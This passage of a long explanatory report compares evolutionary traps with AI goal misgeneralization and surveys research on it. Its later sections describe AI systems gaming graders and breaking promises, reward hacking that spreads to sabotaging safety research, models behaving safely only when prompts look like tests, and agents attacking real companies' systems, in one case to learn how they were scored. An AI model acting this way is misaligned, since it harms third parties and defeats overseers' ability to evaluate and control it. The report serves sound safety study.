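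Sotala argues that people limited the size of their families long before modern contraception. The Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, killed roughly a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 recorded births ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, tend to have small families, while farmers, for whom children are extra workers, have large ones. Sotala thinks that people evolved to weigh children against other things, and that modern life has shifted the balance back towards that of foragers, as Hanson has also suggested. He adds that only 22% of people in one 2022 study neither had nor wanted children.

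This is a good reply to the idea that sex alone used to produce children and contraception then broke the connection. A newborn dies unless somebody wants to look after it, so parents' desire to care for children must always have mattered. The reply is weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong by the standard of fitness, because the 78% includes people who want one child as well as people who want six. Leogao suspects that even foragers had enough children to replace themselves, which many modern populations don't do.

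*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* goes further than Sotala and argues that human intelligence enormously increased our success by evolution's standard. Human numbers have grown, but a population can grow while some of its members are in a trap. We also can't infer from past growth how low fertility will affect human numbers over the next few centuries.

In his exchange with leogao, Sotala separated a weak and a strong version of the comparison with AI. He accepts the weak version, in which a drive keeps operating when circumstances change, even if it no longer has the effect it was selected for. An AI that does what its developers want in one setting may therefore not do so in another. In the strong version, human behaviour has completely diverged from what evolution selected for, so we should expect an AI's behaviour to depart from its intended goal until it is practically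 unrecognisable. Sotala rejects this version because most people still want food, sex, company and children.

The animal cases support the weak version too. A mayfly that lays her eggs on a road is following the same drive as her ancestors. A drive can persist unchanged and still produce a terrible result, so it is only somewhat reassuring that human desires are familiar. But a few striking examples don't show that large departures are normal.

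### Options that people build for themselves

Companies design food to attract customers, whereas paved roads attract mayflies by accident. In nature, sweetness usually came with energy and other nutrients. A manufacturer can change a recipe's sweetness separately from everything else in it, test many versions and sell the one people like best. This process selects new products by taste, the cue itself, so it will tend to find ones that are much less nutritious than their taste suggests.

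At least some people in the industry saw the problem. In his article *The Extraordinary Science of Addictive Junk Food*, the journalist Michael Moss describes how the food executive Michael Mudd presented a plan to address obesity to the heads of large companies (Moss 2013). Mudd wanted the industry to use its scientists to find out what was driving Americans to overeat, to cut back on salt, sugar and fat, and to adopt a code for marketing food, especially to children. Companies could have used their knowledge of what makes products hard to resist to make them less tempting.

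People also invent ways to satisfy a preference while avoiding its unwanted effects. Sweeteners are an attempt to keep the taste of sugar without its effects, and contraception reduces the chance that sex leads to pregnancy. Insects don't invent such options, so human behaviour is harder to forecast than theirs. The forecaster has to guess which options people will create as well as how they will respond to them.

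Some harmful options are hard for one person to refuse. *Evolution of the polycrisis* proposes 14 traps for human societies as a whole, identified in workshops and presented as a first step. One is overconsumption, which is easier to fall into when people live far from where their goods are made and don't see the damage, much as the frog that leaves her eggs in a pond never learns whether it dried out. Another is dependence on fossil fuel infrastructure. A person may want to change but have no practical alternative, so their behaviour shows more about their options than about their preferences.

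### Seeing the trap and staying in it

People can learn about harm they haven't yet suffered, and this sometimes changes what they eat, or even what they like. One of Liu's commenters gorged on sweets while trying to lose weight, felt terrible and lost the taste for them. But many people know the harm sugar does and still eat too much of it.

People may also decide that fitness isn't what they care about. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares imagines an offer to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that is better at whatever the enjoyment evolved to do. He would refuse, and he expects most people would too. He also observes that parents love their children without caring whether the children have genomes.

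*Evolution of the polycrisis* therefore judges human traps by well-being as well as by survival and reproduction. Eating too much sugar can be a trap by either standard. A woman who uses contraception and has no children has lowered her direct fitness, but if she has the life she wants, she has no reason to consider contraception a trap. To predict her choice, the aliens would have needed to know how many children people would want once they could decide.

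## Is natural selection enough like AI training for the comparison to hold?

Natural selection kept whatever genes worked, and one result was a brain that makes plans for its own purposes. Writers on AI are interested in human tastes because it seems developers might do the same thing to an AI system. Researchers have argued for years about whether natural selection is enough like AI training to teach us anything, and the answer depends on which lesson one wants to draw.

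### The case for the comparison

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) supplied much of the vocabulary. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. The algorithm that trains a neural network is an optimizer, because it searches for values of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) that score well. Many trained networks are more like the bottle cap, but training could also produce a network that searches through plans itself, which they call a mesa-optimizer. Its objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training.

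They imagine an agent that earns a reward for reaching the door in each of many mazes, where every door happens to be red. Heading for doors and heading for red things earn the same reward in all of these mazes. If the agent then enters a maze with a blue door and some red objects, we can't predict from its past rewards which it will head for. Its preference between them was hidden in the earlier mazes, as a mayfly's response to asphalt was before there were roads.

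Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an illustration. Plants and most other organisms follow rules set by natural selection, but people also plan, so they can do things none of their ancestors did, such as building computers or deciding not to have children. The researchers warn in a footnote that the analogy probably won't hold up under close scrutiny. By their definition, a mayfly that lays her eggs on a road probably isn't an optimizer, so an organism doesn't have to be one to fall into a trap. But a planner can seek out or build new options instead of only coming across them, as a mayfly does.

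Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), relies on evolution much more heavily. He expects AI to take a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour doesn't. He compares this to human evolution. Our ancestors couldn't reason about genetic fitness, and when their descendants became able to, they invented condoms instead of making fitness their goal.

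Soares's main reason, which has little to do with biology, is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so learners tend to converge on them. Yudkowsky adds that false beliefs lead to failed predictions, which push a learner to correct those beliefs. Neither sees a similar pressure towards the goals developers want. Soares grants that people, unlike natural selection, can foresee the problem and adjust the training, but he doubts current proposals are good enough.

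In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) rely least on the comparison with evolution. They expect systems to learn the goals most consistently correlated with reward, whether or not developers intended them. For example, many tasks require resources, so training may keep reinforcing the goal of acquiring them. They compare this to the human desire for approval, which was correlated with fitness when people lived among a few neighbours. People now use social media to seek the approval of millions of strangers.

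### Pope's objection

The AI researcher Quintin Pope made the fullest case against the comparison in two 2023 essays, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* and *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The second essay won a $50,000 first prize from the funder Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, made a similar argument in 2021 in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*.

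Pope points out that selection and AI training adjust different things. A genome sets up a brain and determines how it learns, much as training code does for an AI. The brain stores what a person learns mostly in the connections between neurons, which correspond to an AI's weights. Training adjusts those weights directly, whereas selection adjusts only the genome, and a brain's connections are lost when it dies. On this view, a person's lifetime is the closest thing to an AI's training, and evolution is more like somebody occasionally editing the training code.

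A 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman illustrates the two levels. Each creature had one network that chose its actions and another that rated its situation. During its life, the creature adjusted the first network to get better ratings from the second. The second network changed only between generations, as creatures whose ratings misled them tended to die. If a creature's second network had rated being near predators highly, learning would have made the creature better at approaching them.

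Pope explains the taste for ice cream in the same way. Someone eats ice cream, the brain's reward circuits respond, and the person wants more. The ancestral environment was never part of this person's training, so the taste is just a habit that reward has strengthened. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding bad actions. He admits that this can be hard, because the reward often comes from a learned scoring model with quirks its developers don't know about.

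Pope argues that ancestral and modern humans are separate learners with different experiences, though people who compare evolution with AI training often treat them as one system in two environments. Two systems trained on different data usually differ more than one system does in two situations, so the comparison makes AI look less predictable than it is.

He also argues that selection could not have made people want genetic fitness. No ancestor had the concept, so people could not vary in how much they valued it, and selection can't work without variation. He compares instilling that desire to making a plane land at a particular airport when you can control only the shape of its fuselage at takeoff.

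Pope attributes the sudden growth of human abilities to culture, which lets people pass on what they learn. Even at two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. Before culture, nearly all of that learning died with the learner. If culture preserves just one part in 10,000 of it, knowledge accumulates roughly 100,000 times as fast as it could through selection.

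To repeat this, developers would have to build an inner learner whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times as much optimization as the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. Pope compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers would learn nothing about their own cars from the resulting explosions.

Pope thinks most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they loved, so he doesn't claim that people simply pursue whatever their brains reward. Values learned earlier can therefore persist when a new option offers more reward, which may be what developers want if those values are good.

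### Which cases does the objection cover?

Pope criticises the comparison with human evolution, and his objection applies less well to many of the animals in traps. A turtle hatchling crawling towards a lamp has had almost no chance to learn anything. It had this response to light before it left the sand, and the only change is that the beach now has artificial lights.

| Case | Where the response came from | Closest equivalent in AI |
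|---|---|---|
| Hatchlings crawl towards lamps | Inherited | A trained system meets new inputs |
| Salmon can't find their home stream in polluted water | Learned early in life | A trained system meets new inputs |
| Crickets raised in silence respond to songs differently from wild ones | Upbringing as well as inheritance | Developers train a second system on different data |
| Gannets follow fishing boats | Learned by following boats | Training rewards the new option |
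| People seek out ice cream | Learned by eating it | Training rewards the new option |

The top two cases are the kind that Pope says human history doesn't provide. They show that once a response has formed, it can go wrong in a new situation, whether selection or learning produced it. This doesn't make selection a good model of gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting an AI's weights.

### Replies to Pope

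Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that understanding why something happened doesn't make it worthless as evidence. He argues that if civilization had developed slowly and people deliberately maximised their genetic fitness, everyone would find that relevant to AI, so it must also be relevant that neither happened.

This is right in principle, but the evidence may be very weak. Suppose evolution had a 1% chance of producing people who seek genetic fitness if training easily instils the intended goal, and a 0.1% chance if it doesn't. Finding such people would favour the view that training easily instils the goal by ten to one. The people we actually find don't seek fitness, which favours the opposite view by only 99.9 to 99, or about 1%. Pope's argument that nobody could have valued fitness is a reason to think both chances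 were tiny.

Mowshowitz's other reply is harder to dismiss. If people's values depend mainly on what each person experiences, an AI's values may depend just as heavily on the details of its training. Developers keep training new systems on new data with new methods, and he doesn't see why that should reassure anyone.

A commenter who debated Pope matched the levels differently. A language model's long training could correspond to evolutionary history, and the particular conversation it then has to make sense of could correspond to a lifetime.

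After developers began training models to reason at length before answering, another commenter asked whether long reasoning now met Pope's conditions for a sharp left turn. Someone replied that developers can train a model on the content of its reasoning, whereas selection can't encode an animal's experiences in its genes, and that the model starts each problem with what it already knows about human values. These differences are real, though the person who replied thinks training on the reasoning is a bad idea.

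Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model, but argues for the same worry without relying on it. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful way of learning and sensible drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to injury. She tests them in Africa, sees that they do well, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, they are drinking Coca-Cola, exploring imaginary worlds in video games and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

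In this story, Ev corresponds to the programmers and a human lifetime corresponds to AI training, as Pope thinks they should. Ev is still surprised, because people kept inventing things that gave them options her tests had not included. Byrnes expects the same of an AI that can develop new ideas and technology on its own. He hopes developers will do better than Ev, but warns that her mistakes look obvious only in hindsight.

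The story depends heavily on Ev being absent for 100,000 years, and Byrnes accepts that close supervision would make a considerable difference. He also presents the opposite view, held by Pope and the researcher Beren Millidge, that good behaviour should carry over further than ability. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. For example, someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be against making one, and an AI could learn that attitude before it learned how to make one. Byrnes questions whether the attitude would survive repeated changes in what the AI knows and can do.

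### Have genes aligned brains rather well?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks evolution has achieved a high degree of alignment across millions of species. Although genes can't perceive or plan, for about 540 million years they have built brains that mostly help them to spread. He attributes this to many specific drives, such as those for feeding, mating and avoiding predators, so he doubts that one master goal will be enough to align AI.

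Miller doesn't find this history comforting, because today's animals descend from the ones that succeeded. Countless others died after learning the wrong things, and people can't risk so many failures with AI. A commenter objected that evolution solves every problem by trial and error, including ones an engineer would find easy. The number of failures is therefore not a measure of how hard it is to align AI.

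*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that if intelligence often led species away from reproduction, we should find traces of clever species that died out, such as ruined cities built by relatives of the elephant. But we know of only one species that has built cities, so the absence of other ruins may just mean that this kind of intelligence is rare.

Both sets of examples are biased samples, since we can't see failed lineages by looking at living animals, and lists of traps omit the preferences that worked. Miller's successes and the known traps are both what we would expect if inherited preferences usually work in the conditions that shaped them and are less reliable elsewhere.

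### Comparing the two processes

The differences between selection and training don't all affect the risk of traps in the same direction.

| Feature | Natural selection | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| What it adjusts | Genes that build a nervous system | Weights that produce the behaviour |
| Information in each update | How many young an animal leaves | Anything from one pass-or-fail grade to a correction for every word |
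| Who picks the situations | Nobody | Mostly developers |
| Inspection and correction | Biologists can test a preference but rarely change it | Developers can test, inspect and retrain |
| Early knowledge | No concept of fitness | Human concepts learned from text |
| Variation | Individuals differ | Many copies share the same weights |

Adjusting the weights directly lets developers correct a bad preference once they notice it in training. This makes traps less likely among the options that training covers, but it doesn't determine what the model will prefer among other options. The maze agent could earn full reward in training whether it was following doors or redness.

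The more information an update carries, the more wrong rules it eliminates. If an animal is equally likely to leave any number of young from zero to seven, its lifetime total provides three bits of information (log₂ 8) for all its genes combined. A language model learning to predict text gets feedback on every word, which should make traps less likely. But if developers grade a long task only as a pass or a fail, each attempt provides at most one bit. That part of training is closer to selection, and a shortcut that passes gets the same grade as a sound solution.

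Developers can also prepare a system for changes that haven't happened yet, whereas turtles could not evolve on lamplit beaches before there were lamps. If a developer paints some of the doors blue during training, an agent that follows redness loses reward, so traps become less likely for any change that the developer thinks of. Traps also become easier to foresee, because developers can record what the system met in training, while the biologists who studied túngara frogs had to infer extinct calls from living species. These advantages shrink when a system can find options that nobody thought to include.

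Testing and retraining should make AI traps easier to foresee and repair, unless the system can tell a test from real use. Ngo and colleagues warn that punishing such a system may teach it to misbehave only where it expects nobody to notice. They mention digital organisms, described in 2001, that evolved to recognise evaluations and stop their unwanted behaviour until the evaluation ended. Biologists don't have this problem when they test which surfaces a mayfly prefers. Byrnes adds that even if a system doesn't behave differently in tests, results from before release can't give high confidence about it if it will keep learning. As a comparison, he says he has seen plenty of human behaviour but still has very little idea what people will be like in the distant future.

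Pretraining, in which a language model learns from a vast amount of mostly human writing, may be the most hopeful difference. Responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Carlsmith (2025) points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean early in training. Selection could not attach human motives to a concept of fitness, because humans had no such concept when those motives evolved. A model can understand honesty without being motivated by it, but Carlsmith thinks that early understanding makes the motive more likely. This should make traps less likely, and easier to foresee if the model's cues are concepts that people share.

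Carlsmith also thinks that people who treat strange failures as evidence should give the same weight to good behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Ngo and colleagues give the example of a model trained to follow instructions in English that also followed them in French.

He still finds it plausible that models have alien motives, which would make their behaviour harder to predict. He argues this need not be disastrous, because an AI that reliably follows instructions and rejects dangerous options doesn't have to want exactly the future people want. But he is alarmed at the idea of having to rely on this with AIs smarter than humans.

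Copying makes a trap more damaging without making it more common. Suppose each of 1,000 systems has a 5% chance of a harmful preference. If the chances are independent, about 50 systems will have it. If the systems are all copies of one model, there is a 95% chance that none has it and a 5% chance that they all do. If they all do, there are no avoiders left, much as at Schneider's Meadow once every female butterfly tested preferred plantain. But testing one copy reveals a lot about the others, and developers can replace them all at once.

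A process closer to natural selection may operate between generations of models, because developers keep using the models and methods that test well. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) gave simulated models sets of beliefs, and each belief had a test score and a true value. Models with higher scores contributed more to the next generation.

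In the simplest version of Eicher's simulation, the share of beliefs that scored well but did harm rose from an expected 25% to about 35% when test scores had no connection with true value. There were none when scores matched true value perfectly. In the most elaborate version, only the combination of better evaluators, changing tests and random changes to the models' beliefs made harmful beliefs significantly rarer without lowering test scores. The models are collections of numbers rather than trained AI systems, so the simulation shows how repeated testing could favour harmful traits but not how often it does.

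### Which lessons survive?

Pope's objection defeats the lessons that depend on the specifics of natural selection. People's indifference to genetic fitness is little evidence that developers can't train an AI to value what they intend, because our ancestors had no concept of fitness for selection to act on. If culture explains the sudden growth of human abilities, that growth is also a poor guide to how AI will develop. We also can't use the speed at which butterflies or snakes evolve to estimate how long correcting an AI would take, since developers don't have to wait for a new generation to be born.

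Other lessons apply to any learner fitted to limited experience. Past success doesn't determine how a mayfly, a person or a maze agent will respond to something outside that experience. A learner that picks whichever of many options looks best will tend to pick ones it has overestimated, whatever process produced its errors. We can also predict more about a learner's behavior if we know which cue it follows and what it had to tell apart in the past than if we know only what the learning was for.

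Soares argues that the world corrects beliefs more reliably than goals, which could be true or false of AI regardless of what happened in human evolution. Byrnes's argument depends mostly on how long people leave an AI to learn and act without checking on it.

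## What have AI systems done with options absent from training?

An AI failure is a trap if the system takes a worse option over an available better one because it follows a cue that marked good options in training but no longer does. "Worse" here means worse by the intended objective, which takes the place of fitness. A system can also do harm with an option it never had in training without falling into a trap. If training rewarded the harmful behaviour, the scoring was wrong, and the system is doing what it learned. If the system couldn't tell the options apart or couldn't carry out the better one, it made an ordinary error.

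The most useful evidence comes from experiments that change only the cue, as adding white lines to a solar panel does.

### Coins, cheese and monsters

The agent that ignored the moved coin was playing CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents still dodged the enemies but generally ran straight to the right-hand end.

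An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate means little without a comparison. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The difference is about 8% of the coins that the baseline missed (3.63 / 44.5), and the trained agent may have done better only because it was better at staying alive.

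This is a good example of a trap because the agent was competent, it ran past coins it could have taken, and its reward in training had always been correct. The cue it followed is a little less certain, because heading for a tall wall would have worked as well in training as heading right. Further tests by Langosco and colleagues suggested that it was heading right. They also found that the part of the system that chose actions had learned a different goal from the part that estimated future reward, so a single system may not have a single trained objective.

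Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it.

Langosco and colleagues also tested agents in mazes that contained either cheese or keys and chests. Shah and colleagues studied a sphere-visiting agent that followed a misleading partner. They also tested an agent in a game with monsters and a language model on arithmetic.

| Task | Situations the system had learned from | New situations | What it did |
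|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese in a maze | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |
| Collect apples and avoid monsters | Games of 25 steps, with monsters nearly always present | Games of 200 steps, with the monsters often gone | Kept collecting shields and got fewer apples |
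| Work out a sum, asking for any unknown values | Two unknown values | Between none and three | Asked a needless question when there were none |

In the maze, varying the cheese's position slightly during training was not enough. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere in a quite large region around it. In the monster game, longer training games solved the problem. Games of 100 steps continued after the monsters were gone, and an agent trained on them behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

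The arithmetic case involved Gopher, a language model with 280 billion adjustable numbers. Its prompt contained ten worked examples, each with two unknown values, and an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known. Gopher handled problems with one or three unknowns correctly. But when there were no unknowns and it only had to add 6 and 2, it produced the question "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that created its own new situation. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it usually felled every tree, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time until it learned to leave some standing. It could recover because it was still learning and the trees eventually regrew. When the researchers set the minimum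 rate of regrowth to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could never recover.

In one of the maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, revealing a preference for colour over shape that had been hidden during training. The training reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so whether the gem was the wrong choice depends on what the developers intended.

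In nearly all of these cases, researchers designed the training and the test so that two goals that led to the same behavior in training would lead to different behavior in the test. The results are good evidence that traps can occur in AI, but not of how often they do. The sphere-visiting agent is better evidence on frequency, because another team had trained it for their own purposes.

### When the grader and the developers want different things

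Much of a language model's training is reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often an automatic one, scores the model's attempts at a task. The model can learn to pursue high scores instead of what its developers intend, and nobody will notice as long as both goals lead to the same behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They made two copies of each of several versions of OpenAI's o3 model, which had no safety training and were saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents with those preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be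 honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's behavior depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. When the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, even though they also described the leadership as wanting the task finished.

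The researchers repeated the comparison in 14 coding evaluations, using trivial matters such as whether to write double quotation marks. Later versions again tended to side with the grader more than earlier ones did, though the trend varied between evaluations. The balance between other parties, such as users and developers, changed much less. The researchers also studied a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat on tests. What it had read about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

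The researchers used documents to describe the grader's preference because a model that reads about it in its instructions may suspect a test. In one example they selected, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted.

This is better evidence of preference than most field studies of animals provide, because the researchers changed what the model had learned about the grader and saw its choices change. It is less clear that the model was in a trap. The grader's approval could be a cue that had accompanied good work until the documents separated the two. But the later version had broken its promise at about the same 87% rate before it read any documents. Its training may have rewarded finishing tasks by dishonest means, in which case the scoring was wrong.

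These versions of o3 also lacked the safety training that developers normally add, and o3 is far behind current models, so we can't apply the percentages to models in use. But the tendency isn't confined to o3. OpenAI notes that versions of several frontier models saved during training reason about what their grader wants without any special prompting.

Varying the training situations, the remedy for CoinRun, may not work here. When Langosco's team moved the coin, running to the right stopped earning reward, so training could correct it. But a model that correctly predicts its grader earns full reward however much the situations vary.

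### When learned cheating spreads

Reward hacking is cheating that exploits a flaw in the scoring, such as writing a program that quits before its tests can fail. Models learn to do this because the flawed scoring rewards it, so the cheating itself isn't a trap. But researchers have also studied what these models do in situations where nobody rewarded them for cheating.

In late 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and trained it on some of the company's real coding environments. Other bad behaviour appeared exactly when the model learned to cheat, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) reports that this behaviour included sabotaging safety research, cooperating with hackers and framing colleagues.

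How far the misbehaviour spread depended on how the researchers had presented the cheating. When they described cheating as acceptable during training, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. As with the túngara networks, the same behaviour in training could lead to different responses to new options.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives an example of such a prompt. The prompt tells the model that one purpose of the training is to find weaknesses in the environments, and asks it to cheat whenever it can because that will help the developers. The paper found that training on synthetic documents, the technique Højmark and colleagues used, did not protect models against the spread.

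Other teams have found that misbehaviour spread much less. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, followed up the Anthropic study without using a company's own training environments and found only some of the wider misbehaviour. In reply to a comment, they agreed that this misbehaviour was too rare, and their error margins too wide, to say much about whether presenting cheating as acceptable had helped. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments but did not become more broadly misaligned.

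The kind of model seems to matter too. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems and 26 ways to cheat on them. The team found it harder than expected to get models to learn to cheat through reinforcement learning, and suspects this is because Alibaba's Qwen 3 models tend not to carry cheating over from one coding problem to others. When the team instead trained models on examples of cheating, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily than Qwen 3 did.

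IBM researchers built four training games with loopholes. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that models learned to exploit all four. What they learned carried over to other tasks, helped them find new exploits faster, and passed to "student" models trained on their output. The conference abstract, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, says the models "often" learned to exploit the loopholes, while an earlier version, *Capability-Oriented Training Induced Alignment Risk*, says they did so "consistently".

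IBM Research emphasises that this can happen even when the reward is correct, but that doesn't describe most of its games well. Three of them rewarded the wrong thing. One rewarded models for claiming that their answers were right and rarely checked whether they were. Another scored summaries by how many words they shared with a reference text, and a third let models alter their own score.

The remaining game comes closer to a trap. Models learned to behave safely when a prompt was styled like a test and unsafely when it looked like ordinary use. They relied on writing style instead of on what made a request harmful. As a result, an auditor who writes formally could see only safe answers while a user who makes typing mistakes gets unsafe ones.

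Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's environments that they knew it could cheat. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems to get an answer key, in one case after describing its target as real. It also tampered with its own reward. The version they started from never made an unauthorised attack.

But the model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no harmful way to score higher. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself, whereas the model in the 2025 study had sabotaged research. The two studies used different models and environments, and only the 2025 researchers gave their model hints about how to cheat, so we can't tell which of these differences matters. Qi and colleagues also warn that ordinary alignment tests would barely have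 revealed that anything was wrong with their model.

### Real systems that looked like a simulation

In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test asked a model to retrieve secret information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models received the same cue as in an isolated test, but the facts behind it had changed, as when foresters spray a wood without altering its leaves.

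In July, Anthropic first attributed the attacks to a sincere mistake, because the models' written reasoning described the internet as a simulation and the company took this to be what they believed. In a fuller assessment in September, it concluded that the models had read the evidence selectively, in ways that favoured carrying on.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the results the model had received during its run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to have come from real systems. In the run itself, Mythos 5 clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only 1% of its steps. It explained the results as part of the simulation in 72% of steps and ignored the question of whether they were real in the rest. An unreleased research model did somewhat better. While investigating whether the internet was real, it read 31% of the evidence as real, compared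 with 66% for a separate copy.

To find out what was driving the models' actions, Anthropic altered the records of their runs and let the models continue from there. When it added signs of reality just before Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead with the plan in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. If its choice had depended on signs of a simulation, that rate should have changed.

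Telling Mythos 5 outright that it had reached the public internet stopped the original plan in every replay, although in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped the model in 90% of replays when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity followed. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have been continuing what it was already doing more than responding to the cue. Persistence may have served it well in training, which would make this a different trap, but the replays can't show whether it did.

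The research model's actions depended more on what it had concluded. In the original run, it stopped once it recognised a real company's name, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point. It backed off every time Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never when the statement was that the environment was simulated.

Claude Opus 4.7 best fits the definition of a trap, because it relied on a different cue. It identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise, because the company's website was reachable from the test network and its name almost matched the fictional one. In a sealed exercise, anything reachable is part of the exercise. Proof that the company was real did not change the model's actions. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of replays in which it engaged with the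 company's system from 69% to 23%, and a firmer instruction reduced it to zero. When Anthropic asked the model who had authorised it to enter a real company's system, it answered every time that it had no permission.

The incident with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 is weaker evidence of a preference. That model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of another configuration error, and it tried seven more times. The research model also gave up in every replay when Anthropic offered it a way to quit without penalty shortly after its target was gone. So neither model showed a clear preference for carrying on, although both could still have left the outside systems alone.

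Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause in training. Many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to conclude that they are in one when unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that nothing was real. These episodes were concentrated in computer tasks that a flaw sometimes made impossible to solve properly. The model was right each time that it was in a simulation, so it didn't learn from these episodes what to do if it was wrong.

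That history would make a trap likely. But such episodes became rarer as training went on, which suggests that training didn't consistently reward them. A wrong reward may still have contributed, because Anthropic suspects that learned cheating explains much of why some models are more prone than others to break out of their test environments.

### Agents that misjudged their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to obtain a secret string of characters by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. In an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, the string can't be obtained that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

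*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents were trying to achieve. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings without solving their tasks. They didn't simply submit the strings, because they had concluded from a paper about the benchmark that a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any answer obtained the wrong way.

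The agents were looking for clues about OpenAI's scorer at Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, about 60 were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. But the scorer didn't read the records, and the agents could have gotten a perfect score with the strings they already had.

The figures for motives are rough because an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted the agents' reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check its work in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the researchers couldn't rule out that its analysis was misleading.

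The agents' mistake about the scorer explains why they looked for clues, but not why they were willing to attack another company to get them. They often wrote that the attack was outside the task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Unlike the Claude models that explained away signs that their situation was real, these agents mostly understood what they were doing and discounted the rules. A few held back, including one that refused to join and another that vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data. A search of the records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

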